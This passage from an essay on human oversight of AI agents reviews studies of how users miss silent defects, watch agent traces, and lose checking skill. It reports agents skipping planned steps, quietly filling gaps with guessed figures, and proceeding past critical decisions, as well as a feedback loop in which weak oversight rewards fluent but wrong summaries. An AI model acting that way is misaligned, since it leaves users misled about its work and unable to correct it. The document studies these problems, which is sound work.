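Users' visible activity can also be a misleading sign of whether they catch mistakes. People did some extra checking in 65 of 71 cases but still missed most of the defects. Those who caught a defect spent 62 percent of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43 percent for those who didn't. Eye movements (recorded with smart glasses), heart rate and breathing did not reliably predict who would succeed.

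Time spent on the task seemed to matter more. Tasks in which people resolved the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for those in which they missed it. But some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that five more minutes of checking would have helped the others catch the defect.

A well-meaning company could therefore measure the wrong thing. A user who opens every panel and asks the agent to check its work twice will appear engaged in the product's statistics and will describe herself as careful. But the company can't tell whether she catches errors unless someone knows where the errors are.

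### What a visible failure does to the next check

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people before the experiment. One had once received a citation to an article that didn't exist, and said that it "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested whether a failure has that effect and how long the effect lasts.

People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. A single success seems to have been enough to put people at ease again.

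The groups are very small, and only six people contributed the 11 tasks. If each task is treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for the 9 percent figure runs from almost zero to about 41 percent, and the interval for the 50 percent figure starts at 29 percent. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. But people resolved about four in ten silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure, so seeing the agent fail had no general benefit. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

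If the effect is real, operators probably won't learn lasting caution from an agent's mistakes. After a failed payment, a parent would check the next purchase closely, but she would go back to glancing at the total after one uneventful grocery order.

### What carries over to people who can't code

Participants with more programming skill resolved more of the silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17 percent, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 percent and the seven advanced ones 57 percent. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did.

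The detection rate ranged from 8 percent to 75 percent across the tasks, depending on the fault, which is a wider spread than the one between beginners and experts. The 17 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate or upper limit for how many of an agent's errors an operator who can't code will catch. The participants were also aged 19 to 35 and worked on short exercises with nothing at stake. One said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked a serious one more.

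The relevant skill is the user's skill in the task the agent is doing. The parent is something of an expert on the aquarium trip, because she knows how old her children are, where they live and which days they can go, and she can read a price list as well as anyone. If she asks the agent to compare two insurance policies, she is a beginner, and the study's results are a good reason to worry, because she may feel just as sure of her judgement.

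Other findings probably do apply to people with no technical training. They also take a finished-looking answer as a sign of a correct one, and need to know what could be wrong before they can check for it. They will be worse off in one way, because the programmers had an agreed list of requirements and a place to run tests, and most household errands have neither.

### What people do when nobody is testing them

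In experiments, people supervise because a researcher has asked them to. For Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 developers described in interviews what they did with agents in their own work. Nearly all used agents several times a week, and 12 worked for the same large company as the researchers. They described four kinds of oversight:

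- setting limits before handing over a task, such as a list of things the agent must never delete
- planning the work together with the agent
- watching while it runs
- reviewing the result

The developers rarely did the third. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did only scanned it quickly. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers had already split the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly and they could check afterwards. Splitting the work is a sensible way to avoid watching for long, and it needs no special display. A parent could do the same by asking for the comparison first and the purchase in a second request.

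When the developers did suspect trouble during a run, it was usually from an indirect sign, such as the run taking unusually long. Stepping in also helped less than one might expect from the pause button. One developer found that an agent given the right information halfway through "doesn't get back on track", and so would stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing results, and how closely they checked depended on what the code was for. One who was working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Developers found review frustrating because they had to go through the code again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else, and because code they hadn't written was hard to follow. One spent quite some time trying to make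 a change about as small as a different font size.

To save time, many users judged the result by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. This is risky because agents routinely skip planned steps.

By contrast, ten of the 12 people interviewed for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) said they often watched the agent to catch errors. All 12 worked at a large technology company and used agents daily, and they included designers, researchers and engineers. The two groups may disagree less than it seems, because Pu and colleagues asked about the minutes spent waiting for an agent, when people have the page open and don't know whether the wait will last "five seconds, or like an hour".

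Watching the agent occasionally helped, as when one person saw it looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But watching mostly felt like a waste of time, because people couldn't follow the trace. One person missed the end of runs "all the time" despite waiting for it. The interviewee most like the parent had no technical background and couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing. That interviewee said, "I basically trust it."

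Doing something else during the wait was no better. Eleven of the 12 switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media, where they sometimes stayed longer than they meant to.

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar for these waits, as a second chat beside the agent's own. Sidecar reads the run as it happens and lists decisions the agent has made without being asked. The user can discuss them there without any risk that the agent will act on a half-formed idea. In a trial with 16 people, participants switched away from the task less and felt more involved in what the agent was doing. Some noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product.

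That is very close to what the parent needs, since "I assumed $25 for the child's ticket" is a decision of this kind. But Sidecar also increased people's mental workload, particularly when its suggestions were too many steps ahead of the agent. The participants were making web apps and videos, which often have no wrong answer, so we can't learn from the trial how many errors such a list would help people catch.

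In the survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 70 percent said they watched an agent more closely when the work was important or risky, and interviewees described supervising it less as they gained confidence in it. Both habits are reasonable, but they don't help when a task looks routine and the agent has guessed at part of it.

No single level of involvement will suit every user. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* collected 400 browsing runs by real users, with more than 4,200 actions by people and agents, and found four patterns of interaction, including hands-off supervision and a more hands-on kind. According to the paper, agents often continue past critical decisions or ask for unnecessary confirmation. An agent that recognised its user's pattern could avoid some of both problems, though it would still have to tell a hands-off user about a guess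 that affects a purchase.

### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They make two separate claims. The first restates the out-of-the-loop problem, that people who mostly approve what an agent does are unprepared to step in. The second is that people who leave a kind of work to agents get less practice at it and eventually lack the skill to judge whether an agent has done it well.

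The first claim has good support from decades of research on pilots and plant operators and from the studies of agents described here. "Push" is a strong word for some cases, because several of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew they weren't checking and had decided the task didn't deserve it. The parent chose not to check, but she didn't mean to miss the one decision that needed her.

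The evidence for the second claim is thinner. It includes studies of AI use in other fields, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues are part of this evidence, but Passi worked on both papers, so they are not quite independent support. None of the evidence comes from following people over months of supervising agents to see whether they catch fewer errors by the end.

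Two results in *Looks Fine to Me* are modest evidence against it. Frequent users of agents were no worse at resolving silent defects than infrequent users, and participants overall resolved more of them in the second half of the session than in the first. But a single session with 36 people can't show the effects of a year of delegation. One of the regular AI users interviewed beforehand thought their coding skills were "getting rusty".

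Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and expects the user to authorise a plan that is already under way. That difference is real, but people may still adapt. The programmers as a group did better in the second half of a single session, after someone had shown them which of their solutions had failed. However, operators rarely get such a report, and the parent, for example, will not learn what a child's ticket costs unless she happens to buy one.

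Some argue that better displays are necessary but not enough, because a tired person is no more likely to read a good explanation than a bad one. In trials, clearer traces raised users' confidence more than their accuracy, which supports this view.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that weak oversight could lead to even weaker oversight. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make users even less careful. Nobody has shown this whole process happening, but the first step is plausible. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved, and a developer who treated every finished task as a success would have recorded those 43 as good work.

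Their remedies include regular breaks, rotating people between tasks, practice without AI, and planting known errors to see whether supervisors catch them. They also recommend that whoever approves an agent's work not benefit from it. An employer could do all of this, but a household can't, because the parent is the agent's user, its only supervisor and the person who wants the passes.

A primer published by the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, breaks effective oversight into four parts: knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing enough of what it does, having real control over it, and stepping in before a small deviation becomes a serious failure. If the agent waits before paying, the parent has control and time to step in. But she may not know that agents fill gaps with plausible numbers, and she can't see that this one did.

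Mitchell and colleagues suggest that software should ask people questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. This would be a good question to ask the parent at the payment, but she couldn't answer it from the basket and the total.
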